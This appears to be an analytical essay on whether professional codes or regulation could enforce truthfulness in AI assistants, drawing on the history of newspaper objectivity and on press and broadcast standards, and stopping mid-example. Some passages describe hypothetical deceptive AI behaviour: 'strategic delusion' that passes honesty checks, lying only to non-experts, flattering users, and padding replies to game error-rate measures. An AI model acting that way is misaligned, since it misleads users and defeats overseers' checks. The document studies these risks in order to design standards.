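# Could professional codes or regulation make AI assistants truthful? Lessons from news and broadcasting

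## What a truthfulness norm is and what could enforce it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is a general-purpose chatbot or agent that is built on a language model and answers people's questions. A truthfulness norm for assistants would be a shared expectation that they state only what is true, strong enough that a company faces some consequence when its assistant falls short. News organisations came to accept a comparable duty of accuracy. Professional codes, complaints bodies, courts and broadcast regulators enforced that duty with mixed success, and it later weakened in some places. Assistants now answer many of the questions that people once took to a newspaper or a search engine, so it matters which of those mechanisms would work on them.

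AI assistants already have a very large audience. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, passed one billion active users in July 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026), and by early December it had about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in the summer (PYMNTS, *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone*), though a monthly count is a looser measure than a weekly one.

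A good share of this use is looking things up. A working paper by OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard, described by Tech Digest, analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. In July 2025, users sought information in 24% of conversations, up from 14% a year earlier. In November 2026, Adam Fry of OpenAI put ChatGPT's search-like queries at about a fifth of Google's volume (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* points out that OpenAI did not explain how it made the comparison, so the fraction is rough.

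News is a small part of what people ask chatbots, so a regime that covered only news would miss most of their questions. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year before, and only 1% call a chatbot their main source. The figures come from a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets, according to the University of Oxford. Weekly use for news is 17% among the youngest respondents and 5% among the oldest. Press Gazette adds that use of chatbots for news is not rising in Britain or the United States. Only 20% of all respondents trust news from chatbots, but 44% of those who use chatbots do.

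### Why language models state falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. A false statement that a language model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

The cause lies in how developers build the models. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This teaches it what plausible sentences look like, but if the training text doesn't include someone's birthday, hundreds of wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, proved that pretraining pushes models towards falsehood even when the training text contains no errors.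 Models learn spelling and national capitals reliably because those recur, but they do badly on one-off facts that follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, the rate of hallucination after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays.

Training text contains errors, and a model that imitates people will repeat their mistakes. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a paper by researchers mostly at the University of Oxford, gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

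In the second stage, developers tune the model towards replies that people rate highly. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that people like agreement, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that they often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. So tuning can teach a model to sound sure when it should not. Most tests of models also reward guessing, because they give no credit for "I don't know".

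Researchers disagree about how much of this developers can fix. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs, while Kalai and colleagues treat hallucination as a problem of incentives rather than an inherent defect. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a model can decline to answer. Web search removes some errors, and abstaining can remove many of the rest, though it makes the assistant less helpful. There is also evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. It would be unreasonable to punish a developer for every false sentence, but much less unreasonable to punish it for statements the model made confidently despite good grounds for doubt.

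### Truthfulness, honesty, accuracy and balance

People use these four words loosely, and a regime that confuses them will punish the wrong thing. Suppose a town is about to vote on a new bridge, and a resident asks an assistant about it. The reply makes ten factual statements, all in the bridge's favour. Nine are correct, but the tenth gives the cost as £40 million when the figure in the signed contract is £60 million.

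Accuracy is the share of factual statements that are correct, here nine in ten. Truthfulness means saying only what is true, whatever the speaker believes, so the one wrong figure makes the reply untruthful. Honesty means saying only what one believes, whether or not it is true. The reply was honest if the assistant mistook an old estimate of £40 million for the real cost. It was dishonest if the assistant had the right figure but gave the lower one because the resident seemed keen on the bridge. The resident would see the same words in either case. Balance means giving fair room to opposing views, which the reply would fail to do even with the cost corrected.

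In practice, nobody can demand perfection. Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if it mostly avoids falsehoods. They would penalise only negligent falsehoods, meaning statements that a contemporary AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

Honesty might seem the more natural demand, since we usually blame liars more than people who are simply mistaken. Evans and colleagues argue against relying on it alone, and their argument is easiest to follow from the definitions, where S is any statement:

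- Honest: if the system states S, it believes S.
- Undeluded: if the system believes S, S is true.
- Truthful: if the system states S, S is true.

An honesty rule does not guarantee that a system is truthful, because an honest system can still say false things that it believes. Suppose an assistant that sells insurance is rewarded for sales in training, and customers buy more often when it tells them, falsely, that the policy covers floods. If a penalty is added for saying anything the system does not believe, the system can drop the claim and lose sales, or it can come to believe the claim, keep the sales and pass every honesty check. Evans and colleagues call the second outcome "strategic delusion". It can arise without anyone intending it, because training favours whatever earns the most reward. A developer could also cause it on purpose, by giving a system false beliefs that mislead customers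 but cause the system itself little trouble.

An outsider also cannot easily tell what a model believes, or whether "belief" is even the right word, and a developer with something to hide could make its model especially hard to interpret. Large systems may have many parts, and one part could output a claim that another part treats as false. Similarly, a company spokesperson can sincerely repeat something that her colleagues know to be false, and we would still say that the company had lied.

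Truthfulness avoids these problems because the evaluator compares the statement with the world. But someone then has to decide what is true, which is easy for the price of a bridge and hard for the effect of a minimum wage on employment. Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture whoever decides. Their preference for truthfulness seems right for facts that an outsider can check, but the case for it is weaker where the facts are in dispute. They still want honesty checks as part of a wider standard.

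Under these definitions, a system that never says anything counts as both honest and truthful. A rule based on them therefore wouldn't require systems to be useful. That pressure has to come from elsewhere, and at present customers supply plenty of it.

### Norms, rules and enforcement routes

A norm exists when people expect a certain behaviour and criticise those who don't follow it. A reporter who invents a quotation, for example, loses the respect of colleagues even if no law forbids it. A rule exists when someone has the power to impose a penalty, as when a regulator can fine a broadcaster for breaking a condition of its licence. Either can exist without the other. Many drivers ignore speed limits and think no worse of each other for it. But rules work far better when a norm supports them, because an enforcer can pursue only a small fraction of breaches and has to rely on most people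 complying anyway.

News has given rise to six main routes of enforcement.

- A professional code is a set of written rules of conduct that an occupation adopts for its own members. Colleagues and employers give it whatever force it has.
- A complaints body, such as a press council, hears complaints from the public outside the courts. It can find against a publisher and call for a correction.
- A court claim lets someone whom a false statement has harmed seek damages, for instance for defamation.
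- A broadcast licence can make accuracy a condition of permission to broadcast. The regulator's ultimate threat is to withdraw the permission.
- General regulation places duties on all firms of a certain kind by law, whether or not they need a licence to operate.
- Market reputation needs no official at all. Customers who catch a source in a falsehood can go elsewhere, provided they do catch it.

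These means of enforcement were developed for human speakers, and some fit a machine badly. Evans and colleagues point out that many laws against falsehood require an intention to deceive, and it is unclear what that would mean for a language model. A model also need not care about its standing among its peers. Penalties have to fall on the company that built or deployed the model, and that company can often plausibly say that the falsehood was an accident.

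### How an assistant differs from a newsroom

Everyone who buys a newspaper reads the same words, so if it prints the wrong cost for a bridge, the engineer who designed the bridge can see the mistake and write in. An AI assistant writes a separate reply for each person, in private. Evans and colleagues describe the worst case, a system that tells experts the truth and gives falsehoods only to the people who know least about the subject, so that nobody who could expose the falsehoods sees them. Separate, private replies make enforcement harder, especially for complaints bodies, which depend on readers noticing errors.

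Readers do not reliably check, either. In 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news, and 4% of respondents, a little under half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. Users can question an assistant directly, unlike a newspaper, and asking follow-up questions is the most common thing people do with chatbots for news. But those questions go to the same system that made the mistake.

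An assistant also has no reporters. An editor who wants a false story has to find someone to write it, and that person can refuse, resign or tell a rival paper. The threat of exposure makes it somewhat harder to publish lies. Automation removes this check, so enforcement gets harder here too. Professional codes lose the most because they rely on individual conscience at the moment of writing. A developer's engineers can still object to how the company trains a model, but they don't approve each reply. As a possible substitute, Evans and colleagues suggest that a developer could build a system that its customers cannot induce to lie. That would be a stronger safeguard than any journalist's conscience for as long as the developer chose to keep it.

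Having few suppliers makes enforcement easier. ChatGPT and Gemini each have hundreds of millions of users or more, so a regulator or a newspaper running an investigation can reach most of the public's assistants by dealing with a handful of companies. Evans and colleagues expected this concentration to be temporary, because other groups often reproduce leading results within months. A national law may not reach a small developer abroad, but they suggest that gatekeepers such as app stores could then enforce the standard. Concentration also makes the enforcer a target for capture, because whoever controls the body that judges two or three companies' answers has influence over what a billion people hear.

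Testing before release is a clear advantage over news, because a developer or an outside examiner can put ten thousand questions to a model before any customer uses it, and no editor can do that with a job applicant. This makes certification possible, meaning that someone tests a system and vouches that it meets a standard. Certification works only if the company releases the same system that the examiner tested, and the system stays the same after release.

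Logging also makes enforcement easier. A company can record every reply with its context, so an adjudicator can later rule on a particular statement. Doing the same to a reporter would take constant surveillance, which nobody would accept. But the records are sensitive. Fry named health and finance among the subjects on which ChatGPT searches the web for up-to-date facts, and few people want a stranger reading those conversations. Partly for this reason, Evans and colleagues suggest automating some or all of the checking. Where a company keeps logs, it can read its assistant's replies but outsiders can't, so the difficulty of policing private answers depends a good deal on who else may read the logs.

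## How accuracy became a norm in news, and whether AI developers face the same pressures

For much of the nineteenth century, Americans did not expect their newspapers to be fair. Most papers openly belonged to a political party. By the 1920s, editors had a written code that called for truthfulness, accuracy and impartiality. Historians and economists disagree about what caused the change. Some of the causes they propose could also affect AI developers, while others seem specific to newsrooms.

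Most of the research concerns objectivity, which requires more than accuracy. *The objectivity norm in American journalism* (Schudson, 2001) describes it as a rule that journalists should separate facts from values, report only the facts and represent each leading side fairly. Accuracy came before balance. From the 1830s editors boasted of how fast and accurate their news was, and saw no conflict in also covering only their own party's speeches. Before opinion polls, people judged a candidate's chances by the size of his rallies. A Republican paper that accurately described a Republican rally but left out the Democratic one could therefore mislead its readers about the election.

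### Schudson's four conditions

Schudson, a sociologist of news, asks how a habit turns into a norm. Most people like ice cream, but nobody thinks those who dislike it have failed in a duty. He identifies four circumstances in which a group starts to state its habits as moral rules.

Two of them concern solidarity, and he traces them to the sociologist Émile Durkheim. Groups state their rules at ceremonies such as annual meetings and awards banquets, where a speaker has to say what the members stand for. They also state their rules when they meet or clash with outsiders and want to mark the difference. The other two concern control and come from Max Weber. An organisation too large to train newcomers informally has to spell out its practices for them. Managers also like to bind their subordinates by rules, even if they would rather use discretion themselves.

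American journalism met these conditions gradually. By the 1880s reporters had their own clubs, bars and working methods, including the interview, which hardly existed in 1865. Newsrooms had also grown, and the New York *World* employed 1,200 people by 1895. After the First World War, reporters were surrounded by press agents. One critic counted nearly a thousand "bureaus of propaganda" in Washington by 1920. Reporters had only recently become independent of the political parties, and objectivity gave them a way to show that they were not serving anyone else's interests.

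As evidence that editors promoted objectivity to control reporters, Schudson points out that foreign correspondents, whom editors could not supervise or second-guess, had much more freedom to pass judgement on events. In the 1930s publishers also used objectivity as an argument against the newsroom union, asking how a reporter could be objective if he joined it.

Schudson rejects two simpler explanations. In one, the telegraph made words expensive, so reporters cut their prose down to facts. In the other, newspapers stopped taking political sides because they could make more money by selling to both Republicans and Democrats. He objects that these would explain at most why journalists wrote as they did, not why they came to condemn colleagues who wrote differently.

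The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the telegraph made papers less biased. Donald Shaw, a journalism historian, studied how Wisconsin papers covered presidential campaigns. The share of stories that came by wire rose from zero in 1852 to 47% in 1880, but bias did not fall. By 1884 the share had reached 89%, and bias had dropped sharply. If wire copy made papers fairer, bias should have fallen during the first increase too. Schudson suspects that 1884 was simply an unusual year, because several prominent Republican papers had abandoned their party's candidate, James G. Blaine.

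His case against the market explanation is weaker. Daily readership grew from 3.5 million in 1880 to 33 million in 1920, and he argues that during this boom almost any style could pay, including the fierce partisanship of William Randolph Hearst's and Joseph Pulitzer's best-selling papers. That shows partisanship could be profitable, but not whether the market pushed the average paper toward it or away from it.

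### The market explanation

In *The Rise of the Fourth Estate*, Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin (2006) tried to measure that push using data on daily papers in about 150 of the largest American cities. In 1870, 11% of the dailies that covered politics called themselves independent of the parties. In 1920, 62% did, or 40% without the papers that called themselves "independent-Republican" or "independent-Democratic". Until 1910, most of the growth came from new papers that were independent from the start. After that, existing party papers became independent.

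A newspaper can call itself independent without becoming any less biased, so the three economists also looked at language. In a digital archive of mostly small-town papers, they counted the pages containing "slander" and related words, then divided by the number of pages containing the neutral word "January". The ratio fell from about a twelfth in the 1850s to a thirtieth by the 1920s. The relative use of "honest", a word often used to defend one's own side, roughly halved between the late nineteenth century and the 1920s.

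The economists looked most closely at two corruption scandals fifty years apart. In the Crédit Mobilier affair of 1872, the New York *Sun* published a letter in which a congressman, Oakes Ames, listed the politicians to whom he had sold shares in a railway construction company on very generous terms. Nearly all were Republicans. In the Teapot Dome affair, which began in 1922, a Republican interior secretary leased naval oil reserves to businessmen who had lent him money. For each scandal, the economists gathered every article in seventeen dailies from two short periods, one when the news broke and one when the affair came to a head. They recorded which of a list of established facts each paper printed, how soon, and at what length. To measure spin, they counted how often the first two paragraphs of each article used the word "lie" or its synonyms, which papers used to dismiss a charge, and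 the editorial "we", which papers used to press one.

When the Crédit Mobilier scandal broke, Republican papers loyal to President Grant used "lie" or a synonym 1.6 times per article, compared with 0.3 times in Democratic and anti-Grant papers. The hostile papers used "we" more often. Of the eight loyal papers, four never properly reported that the letter existed, and the other four reported it about two weeks late.

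By the time of the Teapot Dome scandal, charged language had almost vanished, so the economists could not score papers on it. Some papers still left out news, however. Republican papers in Albany, Philadelphia and Waterbury printed nothing about the oil leases for more than two weeks after the story broke. But readers in more cities could now choose an independent paper. The share of large cities with a daily but no independent one fell from 78% in 1870 to about 15% in 1920.

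To explain the change, Gentzkow and colleagues model an owner who has a story that would embarrass his own side. He prints it if

C(a − c) + rθ > 0.

Suppose a newspaper owner decides whether to print a story by adding the profit from extra sales to what he gains or loses from its effect on his political side. The profit depends on how many extra people would buy the paper for the story, the advertising revenue from each reader, and the cost of printing a copy. The political gain or loss depends on how far the story helps or hurts his side, and on how much he gains from helping it, whether in satisfaction or in bribes. If a story would sell 10,000 extra copies at a profit of one cent each, but lose him $80 in government printing contracts, he makes $100, loses $80, and prints it. If it would sell only 5,000 extra copies, he would make just $50, so he suppresses it. Between 1870 and 1920,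 cheaper paper, faster presses, more advertising and bigger cities all raised the profit from extra sales, so more owners should have found it worthwhile to print such stories.

The data offer some support for this. The independents' share of circulation rose faster in cities that grew faster, and population growth predicts about a third of the total rise. The economists attribute much of the rest to cheaper production and more advertising, though they acknowledge that they can't separate the causes, which all moved together. The model also has an important limitation when applied to AI, because owners in the model can print or suppress true stories but can't invent false ones. It therefore covers slant and omission but not fabrication, which is the characteristic fault of language models.

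The economic account and Schudson's could both be right. The economists measured what newspapers printed, but their data don't show whether anyone felt obliged to print it. Schudson is mainly trying to explain that sense of obligation. It's quite possible that larger markets made independence profitable and that reporters and editors then came to see it as a virtue, for the reasons he gives.

### Partisanship from 1880 to 1980

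Both accounts, like most writing on the subject, concentrate on the years before the mid-1920s. Hirano and Snyder (2024), in *Measuring the Partisan Behavior of U.S. Newspapers, 1880 to 1980*, followed 414 long-lived papers for much longer. They classed each as Republican or Democratic from its behaviour before 1920, when many papers still printed their party's candidates under the masthead at election time. Then they counted pages that mentioned each party's conventions, primaries, committees and rallies, together with phrases that supported or insulted a party, such as "Republican victory" or "Democratic machine".

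From these counts they calculated the Republican share of each newspaper's party coverage. Their main measure is the gap in that share between Republican and Democratic papers in the same state. Comparing within states matters because any paper in a heavily Republican state has reason to write more about Republicans, who hold most of the offices.

The gap averaged 0.26 in 1884–1890, 0.15 in 1914–1920, and zero in 1974–1980. More than half of the decline came after 1920, though more slowly, over sixty years instead of thirty. The standard story, that the press broke with the parties around the turn of the century, fits only the early part. No single event, such as the election of 1896 or the arrival of radio, can explain a decline that lasted almost a hundred years.

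These figures don't fit either explanation well. Hirano and Snyder found that county population, a rough proxy for the size of the advertising market, accounted for little of the decline, as did local voting patterns. The spread of radio and television had no detectable effect, and even several factors combined left most of the change unexplained. They acknowledge that better data on advertising might support the economic explanation. Schudson thought that objectivity already guided journalists' daily work by the time they wrote it down in the 1920s, but on this measure much of the decline was still to come.

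Newspapers gave up insults before they gave up unequal coverage. The two groups of papers differed least in how often they accused a party of corruption or waste by the 1930s, about forty years before the difference in their overall coverage disappeared. The reporting of Teapot Dome, which used sober language but left out stories, fits this pattern. Hirano and Snyder suggest that professional standards may have discouraged openly disparaging words, but they did not test the idea. It is plausible because colleagues can notice a printed insult much more easily than a missing story.

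### Codes without penalties

The American Society of Newspaper Editors put the norm of accuracy in writing in 1923, when it adopted its Canons of Journalism at its first convention. According to the News Leaders Association, the society's successor, the idea for the society came from Casper Yost of the *St. Louis Globe-Democrat*, who told fellow editors around a campfire of his dream of an ethical organisation for their trade. Schudson quotes one principle from the Canons headed "Sincerity, Truthfulness, Accuracy" and another that news reports "should be free from opinion or bias of any kind". The Canons also made it a newspaper's duty to correct its serious mistakes promptly and completely, whatever their origin.

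The American Society of Newspaper Editors attached no penalties to its *Canons of Journalism*. In the article on decency, reprinted in Yarmouth Schools' *Student Publications*, the editors described themselves as "lacking authority to enforce" the canons and hoped that public disapproval would deter offenders. They could presumably have threatened expulsion, since a society can usually expel a member even if it can't fine one. The editors revised the text in 1975 and renamed it a Statement of Principles, according to a note to the *Canons*, and left its enforcement to conscience and employers.

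Reporters also adopted the editors' code, the Canons. Ten students at DePauw University in Indiana founded a journalism fraternity in 1909, and it borrowed the Canons in 1926, according to CJR's *Revising the Ethics Code* (2026). The fraternity became the Society of Professional Journalists, which wrote its own code in 1973 and revised it in 1984, 1987, 1996 and 2014. Under the 2014 version, journalists should take responsibility for the accuracy of their work and verify information before releasing it. But the Society of Professional Journalists' *SPJ Code of Ethics* describes itself as a guide, "not a set of rules", and notes that it can't be legally enforced because of the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech. The First Amendment would not stop a private society from disciplining its own members, so the society has chosen not to have internal penalties.

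In October 2026 SPJ members approved another revision, with 93% of votes in favour (SPJ Colorado, *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges*, 2026). The revised code covers machine-generated content and remains voluntary. The draft published in August avoided the term "AI" so that the code would not become outdated. Under the draft, technology does not excuse inaccuracy, and journalists are responsible for their work whatever tools they use. A reporter who prints a chatbot's mistake would therefore have to answer for it, but the code does not apply to the company that made the chatbot.

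The society's reach is modest. It has about 4,000 members, and a third of American journalists were freelance or self-employed in 2023, according to ABC News' *For a century, journalists have had a voluntary ethics code* (2026). Liz Kelly Nelson, who runs an organisation for independent journalists, told CJR that she was unsure how relevant the code still was. Kevin Smith, who has worked on three revisions of it, said the work had sometimes felt like "spitting into the ocean".

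Codes without penalties can still have some effect. Newspapers grew steadily less partisan for half a century after 1923, although nobody has shown how much the Canons contributed. Editors could dismiss reporters who broke the rules, so the code had some force in newsrooms where editors wanted to follow it, but it had much less force over owners.

### Why Europe was different

Schudson offers several reasons why objectivity took hold later and less fully in continental Europe than in the United States. Public relations was a smaller trade in Europe, so journalists had less to distance themselves from. European states already had civil services with some independence from the parties, whereas American reformers had to campaign for one, and their campaign made party loyalty look corrupt. Continental journalists also tended to see themselves as literary men and political thinkers, and had less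 need of a professional creed to raise their standing. Schudson places Britain between the United States and the continent.

The difference was still there in the 1990s. In a survey from that decade that Schudson cites, only a sixth of Americans who worked mainly as reporters or editors also wrote commentary, compared with over 60% of their German counterparts and about half of the British and Italians. European papers also had the telegraph and large readerships, which is another reason to doubt that either was enough to produce the norm.

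### Whether AI developers face the same pressures

Of the pressures that made accuracy a norm in news, occupational identity applies least well to AI developers. AI researchers have plenty of occasions to say what they stand for, such as conferences and prizes. But no individual writes an assistant's false reply, so colleagues have no author to despise for it. Developers also have no obvious group to define themselves against, as journalists had in press agents. They might come to define themselves against companies whose assistants flatter users or push products, but only if their own assistants do neither.

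Managers at AI developers need control more than those in any newsroom, because nobody can read an assistant's replies to hundreds of millions of people in advance, as an editor could read the paper before it went out. Developers also have to spell out what counts as a good answer for the people who rate a model's answers in training. Schudson's conditions of teaching and control should therefore lead developers to write plenty of rules.

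The pressures that made accuracy a norm in news may not do the same among AI developers. Editors had to rely on reporters' consciences, but a developer can retrain a model without anyone believing that falsehood is wrong. Managers' need for control also doesn't determine what the rules require. If customers prefer an agreeable assistant to a truthful one, rules that make it agreeable will suit managers well.

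Revenue from a broad audience gives some protection against open political bias, because an assistant that campaigned for one party would put off many paying customers. The protection is weaker than it was for newspapers, because an assistant can give a Republican and a Democrat different answers and keep both as customers. A huge audience also gives a government far more to gain from pressuring the company behind an assistant. Gentzkow and colleagues note that their result holds only if the political rewards of bias grow more slowly with readership than the profits from readers do. That was probably a safe assumption for a small-city daily, but it is less safe for a company that answers a billion people.

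Competition on reliability could improve assistants even without a shared norm, since newspapers competed on accuracy long before they had a code. But rival papers covered the same events, and once the *Sun* had printed Ames's letter, people could find out what their own paper had left out. Competing developers never see an assistant's private replies, so they can't expose its errors or omissions in the same way. Users will still catch some errors. A programmer soon finds out that the code doesn't run, but someone who asks when a bridge opened may never learn that the date was wrong. Competition should therefore make assistants reliable first on tasks where users can easily notice mistakes. On other tasks, customers can reward the more accurate company only if somebody measures and publishes error rates.

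## Writing a standard that can be judged

Someone has to write down what counts as an error before anyone can publish a developer's error rate or fine the developer for a falsehood. Four standards from news, two American and two British, could serve as models, and Evans and colleagues drafted a fifth for AI. The same wrong answer can break some of these standards and comply with others.

### The wording of the news standards

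American journalists have a strictly worded code that no one enforces. Under the 2014 code of the Society of Professional Journalists, journalists should "take responsibility for the accuracy of their work" and "verify information before releasing it", and "neither speed nor format excuses inaccuracy".

Publishers that join the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a British complaints body, agree by contract to follow the Editors' Code. Clause 1 requires the press to "take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information or images" (Editors' Code of Practice Committee, 2026). Publishers must also correct significant inaccuracies "promptly and with due prominence" and keep comment and conjecture distinct from fact. Unlike the privacy clause, Clause 1 has no exception for breaches in the public interest.

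British broadcasters answer to a regulator, Ofcom. Rule 5.1 of its Broadcasting Code (Ofcom, 2019) requires news, "in whatever form", to be "reported with due accuracy and presented with due impartiality". "Due" means adequate or appropriate to the subject and the programme. According to Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025), accuracy "entails getting the facts right", and broadcasters must meet a higher standard where a matter is of particular public interest. Under Rule 5.2, broadcasters should normally correct significant mistakes quickly and on air.

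The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, has had a policy against news distortion since 1969. Judge Wright (1985), in *Galloway v. Federal Communications Commission*, set out its key elements. Someone must have intended to slant the news or mislead the audience. Evidence from outside the broadcast, such as instructions from management, unused footage or proof of a bribe, must show this intent. And the distortion must concern a significant event, not a minor detail. Judge Ginsburg (1998), in *Serafyn v. Federal Communications Commission*, added that the FCC treats a complaint as material to a licence only if the broadcaster itself took part in, directed or acquiesced in a pattern of distortion. The policy was still in force in June 2026, when an FCC bureau dismissed a petition against it without considering the arguments, as The Desk (2026) reported.

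### Four choices for the drafter

A drafter has to decide whether a false statement breaches the standard by itself or only when someone is at fault, which subjects to cover, whether to require proof of harm, and whether to judge single statements or a system's error rate. None of the five standards requires proof of harm, but they differ on the other three choices.

| Standard | Fault needed | Subjects | What an enforcer would judge |
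|---|---|---|---|
| US journalists' code | None stated | All journalism | A journalist's work |
| Editors' Code, Clause 1 | Lack of care, though the duty to correct applies even to careful publishers | All editorial material | An article, headline or picture |
| Due accuracy | None stated, but "due" leaves room for judgement | News | A news item |
| News distortion | Deliberate intent | Significant events in the news | A broadcast, and management's part in it |
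| Negligent falsehood | Failure to recognise a likely falsehood that contemporary AI could have recognised | Potentially any factual statement | A statement, or a whole system |

A rule that punished every falsehood would be easy to apply, but no developer could comply with it, since every language model makes some mistakes. A rule that required intent, as the FCC's policy for broadcasters does, would miss most of what goes wrong, because the usual fault of an AI developer is negligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) Authority Over Broadcasters' Programming* (2025), a broadcaster does not violate the FCC's policy merely because it "should have known" that a report was false. A remark about a failed complaint against ABC in the Los Angeles Times' *‘CHILLING EFFECT’ CITED IN FCC DECISION* likewise distinguishes mere "news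 negligence" from what the FCC polices.

A duty of care lies between these extremes, and in practice it becomes a duty to keep records. *The Editors' Codebook* (2026), from the Editors' Code of Practice Committee, describes a magazine that told IPSO it had read a first-person story back to the woman it was about. The magazine had no recording and no signed or dated copy, so IPSO gave the claim no weight and upheld her complaint. IPSO also did not accept accident as an excuse when a newspaper mistakenly put a prepared report of a conviction online before the jury acquitted the man. It replied that the accident showed why publishers need systems to prevent such mistakes. A developer could face the same demands, but judging it by its procedures is risky, because it might answer any complaint about a particular falsehood by pointing to a large testing programme.

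**Subjects.** Ofcom's accuracy rule covers only news, although a separate rule deals with materially misleading content in other programmes. An accuracy rule for assistants that covered only news would leave out most of what people ask them. Evans and colleagues would let strictness vary by subject, demanding more of an assistant that gives legal information than of one that recommends television programmes. They would also exempt some systems, such as untruthful models that researchers build for study and that interact only with their developers.

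**Harm.** To prove harm, an enforcer has to trace what happened long after the statement, which is slow and expensive. A standard based on harm would also miss people who were harmed indirectly or never found out that they had been deceived. Evans and colleagues would therefore judge what the system said and ignore the consequences. One objection is that complaints about trivial errors would then swamp the enforcer. British codes deal with this by requiring corrections only of *significant* mistakes, and an adjudicator can usually tell whether a mistake is significant without tracing its effects. Evans and colleagues would instead increase penalties steeply the further a claim is from the truth. But a slightly wrong drug dose can matter more than a wildly wrong film length, so a drafter should probably consider both the significance of an error and its size.

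A standard can apply to single statements or to an assistant's error rate. A rule about single statements gives a complainant something definite to point to. But an assistant that answers hundreds of millions of people will break any such rule every day, however careful its developer is, and only an error rate can distinguish a careful developer from a careless one. A developer can lower the number of falsehoods per claim, though, by making its assistant add obvious truths to every reply. A system could also tell the truth almost always and lie only where lying brings the most benefit.

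Simple averages have the further fault that many half-truths can outweigh a clear lie. Evans and colleagues suggest giving each claim an accuracy score between 0 and 1, and counting its falsity as

(1 − accuracy)^a.

With a = 1, ten half-truths scoring 0.5 each add up to 5, as much as five outright falsehoods. With a = 4, they add up to about 0.6, less than one outright falsehood. A regime can use both units. IPSO rules on single articles, but can also investigate serious and systemic breaches and fine a publisher up to £1 million. Someone also has to define the unit. When Ofcom proposed rules for the BBC's online material, it had to replace "a programme" with "an online item". For an assistant, the unit could be a claim, a reply or a whole conversation.

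### How negligent falsehood would work

Evans and colleagues propose that evaluators first work out what a statement means. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest by volume. The evaluators weight each meaning by how likely a listener is to understand the statement that way. If nine in ten listeners would think of height, the statement scores about 0.9. Evaluators split a long reply into separate claims and check each in context.

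Next they ask whether the claim is unacceptably likely to be false, using everything known by then, including facts discovered after the assistant spoke. The answer depends partly on how confident the assistant sounded. A claim that is 60% likely to be true can still fail if the assistant presented it as certain.

Then they ask whether an AI system could have recognised the problem at the time. One way to find out is to put other systems in the same position. Evans and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that sells hats and claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. If nearly all other AI sales assistants would describe the hats more truthfully, or admit that they didn't know, the claim was negligent. This comparison fails if every assistant has learned to make the same false claim.

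The alternative is a benchmark, a group of AI systems trained to predict the evaluators' scores. A claim is negligent if both the evaluators and the benchmark score it below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a claim that gets 0.05 from the evaluators and 0.1 from the benchmark is a negligent falsehood. If the benchmark gives it 0.8, the claim is still false, but AI systems of the time could not reasonably have spotted it, so the developer is not at fault.

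Evaluators would ignore how capable the assistant was, since otherwise a company could escape blame by releasing a weak one. They would consider what information it could easily reach and what its developer or owner should have given it. They would not have to establish why it made the claim or what it believed, because the standard would ban all recognisable falsehoods, whether deliberate or careless. The drawback is that a dishonest developer and a careless one would initially get the same verdict, though Evans and colleagues accept that later versions might take motive into account.

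Evaluators could raise the standard by replacing the benchmark systems with better ones, so that a falsehood that was excusable one year would be negligent a few years later, or by raising the threshold. Evans and colleagues favour starting with a lenient standard and tightening it, because as AI improves it gets better both at complying with a fixed rule and at misleading people without breaking it. They would keep the general standard low enough that ordinary uses of AI remained affordable, but would set a minimum where falsehoods are especially dangerous, however weak the technology was. It would be fairer to publish each new benchmark before it took effect, so that developers knew what they had to meet.

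All this assumes that the evaluators understand a subject at least as well as the assistant does. In 2021 Evans and colleagues could rely on groups of human experts for almost every question. Relying on human experts that widely is no longer safe, and evaluators will increasingly need trusted AI systems to check untrusted ones.

### A wrong closing time

On election day, a voter asks an assistant when her polling place closes. It answers "9 pm" from memory, without expressing any doubt, although it could have searched the web. The polling place closes at 8 pm, as the election office's website states, and she arrives at 8.30 to find the door locked. None of the four news standards binds an AI developer, but we can imagine that each one did.

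The answer falls short of the American journalists' code because nobody verified it. But the code is written for people who do journalism, and no person wrote this answer, so there is no one to blame. Even if there were, there would be no penalty.

Under the Editors' Code, the developer is in breach because it took no care over a fact it could easily have checked. Finding a web page that gave 9 pm might not have been enough. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee describes a case in which IPSO upheld a complaint against the *Daily Telegraph*, which had confirmed that a leaked government memo was authentic but not that its contents were true. Once the developer learned of the mistake, it would also have to correct it promptly. A correction on a web page would do little for voters who had already received the wrong time, so the developer would need to message them before the polls closed.

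Under Ofcom's rule, the result depends on whether the reply counts as news. Ofcom looks for features such as a newsreader and a running order. A private answer to one voter has neither, so the developer is probably not in breach. A radio station that gave the same wrong time in a bulletin would probably be in breach, because the fact is simple and the public interest is high.

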